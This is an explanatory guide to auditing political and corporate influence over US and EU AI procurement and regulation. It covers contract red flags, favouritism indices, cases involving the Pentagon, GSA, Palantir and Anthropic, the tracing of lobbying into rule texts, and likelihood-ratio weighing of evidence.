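The federal contract database excludes classified contracts (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016, *Political Influence and Government Investment*), and the Pentagon's ordinary awards appear in it about 90 days late. Agencies also don't collect data on bidders' political contributions. A 2018 budget provision forbids them to spend money on requiring bidders to disclose those contributions (quoted in Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs, 2023, *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting*). The auditor has to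 add the contributions from campaign finance records.

### Red flags in contracts

A red flag is a feature of a contract that is more common where favouritism occurs but also has innocent causes. The following four are among the most useful.

| Red flag | How it could help a favoured company | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bidder | Rivals stay away because they think officials have already chosen | Few companies have the necessary security approvals | Why companies that read the notice did not bid |
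| Short tender period | Only a company with advance warning can write an offer in time | An urgent need, or a simple purchase of standard software | The agency's usual deadline for similar purchases |
| Tailored specification | Only one product meets the conditions | The product must work with systems the agency already has | Which products met each condition on the day of the notice |
| Later price increases | The company bids low and recovers the money afterwards | The agency wants more than it first ordered | Whether it paid more for the same work or bought more work |

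Price increases are very common in government contracts. Brogaard and colleagues studied 82,771 federal contracts worth at least $1 million each, from 2001 to 2010. Agencies modified 72.8% of them after signing, and the average value rose from $4.0 million at signing to $12.1 million at completion. Tripling in value therefore doesn't by itself make an AI contract unusual.

### Combining the flags

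Since each flag is weak, Fazekas and colleagues combined seven of them into a single score for every federal contract from 2004 to 2015. The flags include a procedure without competition and a formally open competition that drew only one bidder. To combine them, they used factor analysis. If contracts with one flag also tend to have the others, this method treats all the flags as signs of one underlying trait and estimates how much of it each contract has.

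They then compared the scores with political donations by the contractors' employees. To remove obvious confounders, they compared contracts awarded by the same agency, in the same state, for the same type of product and during the same two-year Congress. An increase in donations from $10,000 to $5 million was associated with a score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 60th. The published figures imply that each tenfold increase in donations adds roughly 0.09 standard deviations, so the method could not detect the effect of a modest gift on one company's contracts.

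Donations to the president's party had the largest effect, and the same increase in donations added a further third of a standard deviation in the agencies least insulated from politics. Fazekas and colleagues also used the rules on who must sign off a purchase, which depend on its value. Where the rules brought a political appointee into the process, donors' contracts showed more signs of favouritism than other firms' contracts.

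No one can observe favouritism directly, so the index needs outside checks. Fazekas and Kocsis (2020) tested a similar index on 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries, and its national averages were consistent with established measures of corruption. Those measures rely heavily on people's perceptions, which may be wrong in the same direction. Another check is whether flagged contracts have worse results. Toth (2024), in *Procuring misallocation*, linked 150,000 public contracts to company data and found that politically connected firms were 18% to 32% more likely to win because they had better access to uncompetitive tenders. Only contracts awarded through competition led to faster growth in productivity and employment.

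The American results on donations also support the index, since a measure of harmless paperwork would not be expected to rise with donations to the president's party. But an auditor can't use the link with donations to prove that the index measures favouritism and then use the index to prove that donations buy favours. The index is best for choosing which agencies or suppliers to examine, and it cannot show that any particular contract was improper.

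### What four studies found

Akey and colleagues cite research from several countries in which connected firms win more government contracts. Four studies, each of a different kind of tie, help explain why.

*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) found that after Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994, companies whose directors had ties to Republicans received significantly more in contracts, and those with ties to Democrats received less. An earlier version, *Political Connections and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Rocholl, Goldman and So, 2007), classified the boards of S&P 500 companies by hand from directors' past political posts and found the same pattern when the presidency changed hands after the 2000 election.

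Expertise is a poor explanation for the losses at Democratic companies, just as it was when lobbyists who had been Senate aides lost income after their senator left. But the new majority may have wanted different goods, and the companies that sold them may have had Republican directors. The results held after adjusting for industry, so this is less likely, but it is still possible because companies in one industry can sell quite different things.

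Politicians can also tie themselves to companies by owning shares in them. *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress* (Tahoun, 2014) starts from the fact that politicians and companies that trade favours cannot enforce the bargain in court. A politician who owns a company's shares loses money by harming it, which gives the company a reason to trust the politician. In an earlier draft of the paper, which covers 642 companies from 2004 to 2007, members' stakes in companies that had contributed to their campaigns were about 32.8% larger than their stakes in other companies. The companies where ownership and contributions were most closely linked also won more government contracts.

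When members of Congress sold their shares, the companies stopped contributing to them and lost later contracts. But a member who had heard that a contract was about to end would also sell, so the expected loss may have caused the sale. Tahoun has some evidence against this explanation. Members who were about to retire sold their shares in contributors but kept those in other companies, and a retirement has little to do with one company's prospects. The preference for contributors also disappeared while members were under investigation for ethics problems. Wei and Zhou found later contracts at companies whose shares congressional leaders owned, and these contracts were especially likely to be sole-source awards (Fortune, 2025).

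The price at signing can mislead an auditor. Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021), in *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, studied the effect of political ties using the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians, which cut those ties for reasons unrelated to the contracts. They found that connected firms bid low and then renegotiated the amounts, deadlines and incentives in their favour. *Getting Around the Lowest-Bidder Rule?* (2020), a note from Boston College, where one of the researchers teaches, describes the low bids as a way to appear fair, though this is an inference about motive. Whatever the motive, an audit that looked only at the winning bid would wrongly conclude that connected firms offered good value.

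The 2016 draft by the same researchers gives an idea of the size of such effects, though it makes a different comparison, between firms that had backed candidates who narrowly won and firms that had backed candidates who narrowly lost. Each additional connection to a winner made a firm 1.9% more likely to get an increase in the contract's value and 2.7% more likely to get a later deadline. Contributions to politicians from places where the firm did not operate had similar effects, so a wish to protect local jobs does not explain them. Since officials change most contracts anyway, an auditor would need thousands of contracts to detect differences this small.

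The study that best separates favours from useful information comes from South Korea. After Lee Myung-bak won the presidency in 2007, he appointed old colleagues and people from his university's business school to run state-owned firms, which award many public contracts. Among the 42 state firms studied, the number run by someone from these two networks rose from three to 12. *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions* (Schoenherr, 2019) found that private companies whose chief executives belonged to the same networks gained extra contracts worth 3% of their assets a year. The extra contracts came only from state firms where Lee had appointed someone from the executive's own network. If the companies had simply improved, they would have won more contracts from the other state firms too.

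Construction contracts that went to connected companies were about 10 percentage points more likely to run into trouble, such as delays and building mistakes, and about 5 points more likely to rise in cost. If the new bosses had chosen these companies because they knew which ones were good, the work should have gone at least as well as before. Schoenherr (2017), a draft of the article, reports gaps of about 40 and 20 points, respectively, where buyer and builder shared a network.

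Schoenherr then looked at contracts that a state firm had signed just before its new boss arrived, so someone with no ties to the builder had chosen it and a friend supervised construction. The work was no worse than on other contracts, but costs still rose more often. The bad work therefore seems to have come from choosing the wrong companies, and the higher prices partly from friendly renegotiation. The main weakness is that only 21 firms with construction contracts had ties to the president's networks. In the United States, agencies' ratings of their contractors' work are not public, which is another obstacle for auditors, but an inspector general can and should read them.

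### A worked example with AI vendors

Suppose an auditor finds 220 federal AI awards, 20 of them to connected vendors. Twelve of those 20, or 60%, had a single bidder, compared with 60 of the other 200, or 30%. If the connections made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

The auditor then sorts the awards by whether the staff needed security clearances and by the type of contract. In this example, the agencies paid for all cleared work at cost plus a fee and for everything else at a fixed price, so both sorts produce the same two groups.

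| | Connected vendors: single bidder | Other vendors: single bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance needed, cost plus fee | 11 of 16 | 26 of 40 |
| No clearance, fixed price | 1 of 4 | 34 of 160 |
| All awards | 12 of 20 | 60 of 200 |

Most of the connected vendors' awards were for work requiring security clearances, which attracts few bidders whoever wins. The auditor therefore pairs each connected award with an award of the same type to an unconnected vendor. Of the 20 matched awards, 11 had a single bidder. The matching narrows the gap in single-bidder rates from 30 percentage points to five, a difference of one contract.

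Matching on clearance removes the evidence of favouritism, but it does not show that officials were fair. With only 20 pairs, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −26 to +36 points. An official who wanted a particular vendor to win could also have demanded clearances that the work did not need, and matching on clearance would then hide the favouritism. It is safer to match on facts that officials could not have set to favour a vendor, such as whether the data was already classified.

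### The Pentagon's agreements and the discount deals

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing, so an auditor who added up the $200 million ceilings would greatly overstate what the companies received.

The usual red flags don't fit these agreements well. Four rival developers got the same spending ceiling, as one would expect if the Pentagon wanted to try several models. Campaign Legal Center's *Trump’s Corrupt Transactions* (2025) puts Musk's spending in support of Trump's 2024 campaign at almost $300 million, yet xAI got no more than Anthropic, which had no such reason to expect the president's goodwill. But including xAI could itself have been a favour. A former Pentagon contracting official told NBC News that the company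 was a late addition to the group. To test this, an auditor would need the list of developers the Pentagon considered and rejected, the dates on which each came under consideration, and the scores officials gave them.

In August 2025 the GSA agreed to discount deals that let federal agencies buy ChatGPT or Claude for $1 each and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. In September it added xAI's Grok at 42 cents. The Campaign Legal Center, citing *Wired*, alleges that White House staff directed GSA officials to contract with xAI. If true, this would be stronger evidence of influence than any statistical flag, because it would show that someone outside the agency intervened for one company. The reason would still be unclear, since the centre also says that Trump and Musk fell out in the spring of 2025 and reconciled only later that year, which doesn't fit well with the deal being a simple reward for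 campaign money.

Prices this low make the bids useless as a test, but Brogaard and colleagues' findings suggest examining renewals. An agency that has built its work around one chatbot will find it costly to switch when the introductory price ends. The auditor should record what each agency pays at renewal, whether it invited other offers, and whether prices rose more for connected vendors.

### Palantir and the Department of Homeland Security

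In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security signed a blanket purchase agreement with Palantir for up to $1 billion. Under such an agreement the department settles the terms once, and its agencies then place orders without a new competition for each one. The agreement itself commits no money, so the spending appears on USAspending under the individual orders.

The agreement would almost automatically score high on a red-flag index because it covers one company's products. Palantir also donated to the ballroom, though it denies seeking anything in return, and the accounts in Trump's name sold more of its stock than they bought that quarter. But Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the department's agencies, has used Palantir's case-management software since the Obama administration. An agency that already depends on a product has an ordinary reason to keep buying it, whoever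 is president.

To help tell whether the department chose Palantir out of habit or favouritism, the auditor could look at how it chose suppliers for its other large software agreements and whether it set out the alternatives in writing. If the reason was habit, the price per user should be no higher than under the earlier contracts, given the larger volume, and most orders should continue or extend existing uses. If agencies that had been satisfied with a competitor's product switched to Palantir soon after the agreement, the auditor should ask who suggested the switch.

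### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

Officials can also use government purchases to punish a company, as they seem to have used tariff decisions to punish Democratic donors. To detect this, the auditor checks whether the company was treated worse than similar companies and whether the penalty went further than the official reason required.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is the most important AI case. The designation is meant to keep out suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on government systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and argued that Anthropic was a security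 risk because it could alter models the armed forces might come to depend on.

Courts have reached different conclusions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both cases. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, with the majority accepting the security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

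Both judgments can be correct, because an official may have a real security concern and also want to punish a critic. The appeals ruling therefore leaves the motive unsettled, and the security concern may have been real despite the California ruling. An auditor can test the motive by comparing the evidence with what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
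| Security | A written risk assessment from before the quarrel; similar scrutiny of other developers that can change their models |
| Contract dispute | The Pentagon ends its own purchases but has no need to restrict anyone else's |
| Retaliation | Harsher measures than the risk requires, soon after public criticism |
| Favour to a rival | Contacts between the rival and officials beforehand, and orders that move to it afterwards |

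The security argument would apply to almost any company that updates its own models, so it matters how the government treated other developers. As the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work and said that the terms reflected similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic had not, and this could explain the difference in treatment. Even so, a disagreement over terms is a better reason for not buying from Anthropic than for labelling it a security risk. The Pentagon had been willing to sign an agreement with the company in July 2025.

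Retaliation would be an abuse of power, but not by itself undue private influence, because the government would be pressuring the company. It would become private influence if a competitor or investor had asked for the designation, or if an official with money in a rival had helped decide it. The auditor should therefore request the officials' calendars and messages with other AI companies from the weeks before the designation, along with the financial disclosures of everyone who approved it. The case may also affect other companies, because a supplier that believes criticism cost Anthropic its government business has a reason to donate and keep quiet, even if nobody asks it to.

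## Auditing AI rules and laws

Rules and laws usually go through several drafts, which an auditor can compare with what companies, charities and others asked for. The comparison shows whose requests got into the text. It doesn't show why officials accepted them, and it misses any influence that came before the first draft.

### How a federal rule is made

After Congress passes a law, federal agencies write the detailed rules that carry it out. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment in writing, considers the comments, and publishes the final text with an explanation. Most proposals and comments are on regulations.gov. Levin (2025) explains in the Yale Law Journal Forum that the Supreme Court treats considering and responding to comments as a legal duty, so agencies have a strong reason to mention them. The White House budget office also reviews important rules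 before publication, and companies can lobby it.

Agencies also publish requests for information, which invite comments before there is a draft. Executive orders and export rules need no public comment stage. Bills change through committee drafts and amendments, and the people who asked for a change may never have put the request in writing.

### Tracing a request into the text

1. Divide the proposal into separate requirements, such as deadlines, thresholds and exemptions. An agency can drop one and keep the next.
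2. Record what each group asked for, which requirement it concerned, and whether it would make the rule stricter, looser or only clearer. Do this before reading the final text. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* groups commenters into coalitions and codes by hand whether each one got what it sought. Grouping also stops 1,000 copies of a form letter from counting as 1,000 requests.
3. Compare the proposal with the final text, and mark each requirement as unchanged, reworded, changed in substance or dropped.
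4. Read the agency's explanation of each change, and note the reasons it gives and the comments it credits.
5. Search for shared wording.

For the last step, software breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and lists the runs that two documents share. Suppose a company's comment and the final rule share 40 runs. Of these, 28 are also in the proposal, which the company quoted, and seven are in the underlying law. The remaining five all come from one 12-word passage, "a developer may rely on a reasonable internal assessment conducted before deployment", so the auditor should count them as one shared passage. The auditor should also remove wording found in earlier rules, technical standards and other public documents, since officials could have taken it from there. Running the same search on comments about an unrelated rule shows how often matches occur by chance.

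In 2013 a project called LobbyPlag used text matching to find passages from lobbyists' papers in amendments to the EU's data protection law. Such a match shows where the words probably came from, but officials may have borrowed them because they were clear. A match is fairly innocent if the words came from a public comment, which opponents could read and answer, but more worrying if they came from a paper that a company gave officials privately.

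Text matching misses requests that officials put into their own words. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, a study of 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings, Fan and Yao (2026) found that using software to score how similar two passages are does not solve this problem. They examined 116 much-discussed requirements that had changed between the proposed and final rules. The software classified 58 of the changes as mere editing, while human readers, who asked whether a company would have to behave differently, classified only 15 that way. A small edit can change what a company must do, as when a reporting deadline moves from three days to 30 and most of the burden is removed.

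### A worked example

Suppose an agency grants 30 of the 60 requests that business groups make about a proposed AI rule, and 10 of the 40 that civil society groups make. Business seems twice as successful. The auditor then separates requests to change what the rule requires from requests to clarify its wording.

| Type of request | Business | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Change of substance | 6 of 30 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
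| Clarification | 24 of 30 (80%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| All requests | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The two groups did equally well on substantive requests. The whole gap comes from requests for clarification, which agencies grant more readily in general. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. The rate was over half for clarifications and significantly lower for substantive requests.

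Chance would still produce a gap in clarifications this large only about 0.3% of the time. An innocent explanation is that companies that have to obey a rule read its definitions closely and notice the mistakes. Even so, the auditor should read all 24 clarifications that business won. If ten of them change what companies must do, business has won 16 of 40 substantive requests, or 40%, twice the rate for civil society.

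Equal rates on substance don't prove equal treatment either. With so few requests, the true gap could plausibly be as large as about 21 percentage points in either direction. A simple count also gives an exemption worth billions the same weight as a minor change to a form.

A change that a company requested can also be a coincidence. In Fan and Yao's data, the agency revised 51.5% of the requirements that drew fewer than five commenters, and most of those had drawn none. A revision to a paragraph that a company complained about is therefore weak evidence of influence. The auditor needs to check whether the change went in the direction the company wanted.

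### What studies of comments have found

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence grew as business's share of the comments rose.

The same pattern appears later, when the White House budget office reviews regulations. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations sent there and found that lobbying was associated with changes during the review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but there was no such effect for public interest groups. According to their summary in The Regulatory Review, *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), however, public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful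 of cases, too few to show much about how officials treat them.

Both studies suggest that business has the most influence when few others take part. That could reflect favouritism, but officials who hear only one side may also accept its arguments in good faith. An audit of an AI rule should therefore record whether anyone opposed each request.

Fan and Yao's results are harder to interpret. Requirements that drew five or more commenters changed 69.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Within a single rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some rules attract many comments and also change a lot, so the rule itself is a confounder. The study does not refute the earlier findings about business, because it sorted commenters only into individuals and organisations, and the organisations include charities as well as businesses.

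How often an agency cites a company's comments is a poor measure of that company's influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) reports a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

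### Comments on AI policy

Tran and colleagues studied comments sent to the government about AI. They collected 40 dockets (the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies, kept 2,664 substantive comments, and counted the sources each one cited.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual companies did, which may mean that companies leave that work to the associations.

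This result counts against the theory that companies win by flooding regulators with technical evidence. Companies may still influence regulators through information, because their most useful facts may concern their own models, and they can state those without citing anyone or explain them in a meeting. Citation counts also measure the amount of support a comment offers, not its quality. Commenters often cited themselves. The 38 who accounted for 55% of all self-citations included 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses, so the habit was not limited to industry.

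The study covers the comments people submitted but not the policies the government adopted. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. An auditor could start with this corpus and compare the comments with the outcomes as agencies publish them.

### Charities that companies fund

Officials often give more weight to an argument when a company and a charity both make it, because the two seem independent. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they are, using data on US federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. According to Chicago Booth's summary, a grant of at least $5,000 from a company's foundation made a charity 76% more likely to comment within a year on a rule that the company had also commented on. This is a relative increase, so a 1% chance of commenting would become 1.76%.

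Companies and the charities they funded also used more similar language in their comments. Companies tend to fund charities that share their interests, but the 76% increase remained after the researchers controlled for this. A grant may buy a charity's opinion, or it may pay for the staff time to express an opinion the charity already held. In both cases, officials may think the company's and the charity's comments are independent.

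The evidence that this changes policy is weaker. In an earlier version of their paper, Bertrand and colleagues (2018) found that an agency's discussion of its final rule was more similar to a company's comments when charities the company had recently funded also commented. But Love found that agencies discuss many comments without changing the binding text.

An auditor can look for these ties before counting who supported a request. American company foundations list their grants in their tax returns, though companies that give directly don't have to list theirs. Experts can also have undisclosed ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that an article calling for a high standard of evidence before strong AI regulation did not list the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article now carries a note that several authors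 have unlisted affiliations and that it reflects only their personal views.

### Carpenter's standard for proving capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out three things that anyone who claims capture should provide:

1. An account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
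3. Evidence that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Showing that an industry benefited from a rule doesn't prove capture, since almost any regulation makes somebody better off. In his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter adds that the public's interest and the industry's may coincide. A revealing document can also prove less than it seems to. In 1892 a railroad lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a company president not to seek the abolition of the federal railroad commission, because it could be "of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss point out that this letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, shows only what one interested observer predicted.

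The hardest requirement is defining the public interest. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the definition from the laws Congress has passed, then asking whether an agency has moved away from them towards what industry wants. This works for an agency's rule, but not when the law itself is under suspicion.

Auditors should also be careful with the word "capture". Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data on 41 drug and food regulations and guidance documents to argue that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they fail to get their way.

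### How experts think AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in early 2024, about how companies influence policy. The table shows how many interviews mentioned each of the most common routes of influence, and where an auditor could look for traces.

| Route | Interviews | Where traces might appear |
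|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems officials take up | 15 | Planned rules that never appear; topics of early meetings |
| Advocacy: lobbying and taking part in formal processes | 13 | Comments, position papers, lobbying reports |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Research funding; authors' disclosures |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 | Company documents that contradict public claims |
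| Officials' deference to people with high status | 7 | Few written traces |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Sponsorship and ownership |

Comparing drafts with comments tests only part of one route, advocacy. It has little to offer on agenda-setting, which came up most often.

Most interviewees did not think that US AI policy was already captured. Their main worry was weak regulation or none, whereas in the classic theory large companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would disagree about what counts as a departure from the public interest. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also showed them a list of routes of influence, which may have prompted some answers.

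### The effort to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that in July 2026 AI super PACs were still pressing for a single national framework that would override state laws. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China.

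Published requests show which policies each party wanted. In March 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House request for comments on a national AI plan by asking for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. OpenAI's request came two months before the House vote, but in December 2024 a bipartisan House task force had already described overriding state AI laws as a tool that Congress could use. The auditor should therefore treat the idea like wording that was already public, and look for specific terms that appeared first in a company's request.

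The House version directly banned states from enforcing their AI laws, while the Senate version made federal broadband money conditional on states not enforcing them. The Senate was using a budget procedure that excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget, which is enough to explain the change, even though it looks like a lobbyist's work. Just before the vote, two senators drafted a compromise that moved towards the ban's opponents by cutting the ban to five years and adding exceptions for child safety and for performers' control of their likenesses.

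Carpenter's second requirement, a shift away from the public interest, is hard to apply here because supporters of a single national rule and supporters of state laws both say they serve the public. One practical test is to list each duty that a federal text would remove from state law, along with the federal duty, if any, that would replace it. The House version had no general federal standard to replace the state laws. A framework that kept the strongest protections would be harder to attribute to industry influence, even if companies had lobbied for it.

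The Senate vote is evidence that the industry could not simply buy this policy. The executive order achieved part of what the industry wanted without a vote or a comment period, so the useful records are its drafts and the calendars of the people who wrote them. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the records of the president's closest advisers, so Congress is the most likely way to get them. Election spending by the super PACs is weaker evidence, since they may support candidates who already agree with them. The auditor would have to find legislators who changed position after the money arrived and compare them with similar legislators who received none.

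### The EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amended it before it became law in 2024. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, so an auditor must also compare the versions in between. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold above which stricter rules apply. To test the claim about the threshold, the auditor would record each draft's date and threshold, and the threshold each company had asked for.

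In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The best-known change would delay the rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and by up to a year, to August 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had published a letter asking for a two-year pause.

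The companies got much of what they asked for, but another good explanation is that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards companies would use to comply. Other proposed changes are more useful to an auditor because late standards do not explain them.

| Proposed change | Ordinary explanation | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for the high-risk rules | Technical standards were not ready | Whether Commission staff planned a delay before the companies' letter |
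| No public registration for systems on the high-risk list that their makers judge to be low-risk | Less paperwork | Who asked for it, and how much money the Commission expected it to save |
| Easier terms for somewhat larger companies, not only small ones | The Commission proposed similar relief in other fields in 2025 | Whether the AI version goes further than the others |

The registration change deserves the closest look because it would make a company's judgement of its own product harder for outsiders to check. The auditor can search the responses to the Commission's consultation of autumn 2025 for requests to drop the registration duty, and count the other requests in the same responses that the Commission refused. The auditor can also use the AI Act's stated purposes to assess the public interest. These include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights,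 but also support for innovation, so the text alone won't settle whether the Commission struck the wrong balance.

Journalists obtained a draft of the package in early November, about two weeks before publication. Comparing that draft with the published proposal narrows the search to a short period, and the auditor can then check the meeting registers for those weeks. The Commission publishes meetings that commissioners, their advisers and senior managers hold with lobbyists, and members of the European Parliament must publish theirs. The entries usually give a subject but not what anyone asked for, so the auditor should match them with position papers the same organisations published around that time. National governments also vote on the text, and their contacts with companies are often much less visible.

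### What the text cannot show

Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, describes how interest groups talk to regulators off the public record before an agency proposes anything. These groups may try to shape the proposal or keep a subject off the agenda.

Comparing a proposed rule with the final one misses lobbying that succeeded before the proposal, so it can rank companies' influence in the wrong order. Suppose one company persuades officials to put all ten of its requests into the proposal, then files a short comment of support, and the final rule leaves the text unchanged. Another company first speaks up in the comment period and wins two of its ten requests. The comparison credits the second company with two successes and the first with none. To catch this, the auditor needs any earlier drafts and the documents and meeting records from before the proposal.

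A blocked rule leaves no text to audit, so the auditor can start from the list of planned rules that the federal government publishes twice a year. One planned rule that has not appeared is the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Agencies drop planned rules for many reasons, including new priorities and a lack of staff, so the auditor should collect all the planned AI rules over several years and check whether those that companies opposed were dropped more often than the rest.

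Oral contacts are the largest gap in the record. The White House budget office publishes the dates and attendees of meetings about rules under its review, but phone calls and conversations at the agencies may leave no record of what people said, as happened in the steel tariff programme. If a change is unexplained, the auditor can ask the agency which meetings its staff held on the subject and whether anyone took notes.

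## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to claim

An audit usually ends with several weak signals and no document that settles the matter. The auditor has to judge how strong the signals are together and claim no more than they support.

### Combining signals

The likelihood ratio measures a signal's strength by how many times more likely the signal is under undue influence than under the best innocent explanation. Suppose chip firms that gave to a president's projects win licences more often than similar firms that did not. If this gap would appear 60% of the time under undue influence and 20% of the time under the innocent explanation, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the signal doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, and a ratio below 1 favours the innocent one.

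Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, defends a simple rule for weighing evidence in court, which is to multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. An auditor who begins by thinking undue influence 10% likely has odds of 1 to 9. The approval gap, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the auditor then finds that political appointees overruled their staff unusually often in donors' favour, a signal with a ratio of 2, the odds become 6 to 9, or 40%.

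Multiplying in this way is correct only if each signal adds something new. Suppose the auditor had instead found that donors received a larger share of the approved chips. Firms that win more licences will almost automatically receive more chips, so this finding repeats the evidence from the approval gap and the probability stays at 25%. The auditor can avoid counting the same evidence twice by asking how likely the new signal would be under each explanation, given the signals already counted.

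Many signals overlap only partly. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how AI models combine reports, k measurements whose errors are equally large and have correlation ρ are worth k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Four independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 16 and raise a 10% probability to 64%. With a correlation of 0.5, the four are worth only 1.6 independent signals, which multiply the odds by about 3 and raise the probability to 25%. Audit signals are not measurements of this kind, so this is a rough guide, but it is better than treating four newspaper stories as four independent sources when all of them may rely on the same two officials.

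Independent weak signals can add up to a strong case. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, points out that ten independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 each are mathematically equivalent to one piece with a ratio of ten billion. The paper still considers the ten more incriminating. One good reason is that a single mistake could invalidate the strong piece, whereas a mistake about one weak piece leaves the other nine intact.

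The conclusion also depends on the starting probability of undue influence. Signals with a combined likelihood ratio of 6 raise a starting probability of 2% to 11%, 30% to 72%, and 50% to 86%. Lazic suggests that a starting probability of 50% may suit many court cases, but an auditor who screens hundreds of decisions can't assume that half of them are corrupt. Since nobody knows the true rate, the auditor should publish the ratio, explain how they estimated it, and show the result for several starting probabilities.

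The choice of innocent explanation matters just as much. Lazic requires the defence to offer a specific alternative story, because "not guilty" does not predict anything. In the next example, the approval gap is three times as likely under undue influence as under decisions made on merit, but officials who simply trust firms on their own political side would produce it as often as undue influence would.

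| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of an approval gap | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue influence | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| Shared preferences | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Merit | 60% | 20% | 33% |

An auditor who treated merit as the only alternative to undue influence would multiply the odds of influence by 3 and greatly overstate the case. The approval gap is evidence against merit, but most of the probability that merit loses goes to shared preferences.

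A p-value is not a likelihood ratio, because it doesn't account for confounders or for how often undue influence would produce the result. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects real favouritism 80% of the time, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the sample is so small that the test detects favouritism only 10% of the time, the ratio falls to 2.

### How audits fool themselves

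Auditors usually look at a case because it already looks bad. If fewer than 1% of decisions are corrupt, most decisions that show a suspicious coincidence can be honest even when that coincidence appears in only 1% of honest decisions, just as most of the schools with a marked gap were honest. Lists of suspicious pairs have this problem. The Campaign Legal Center, for example, lists benefits to Trump next to official acts, and a gift that brought the donor nothing has no obvious place on such a list.

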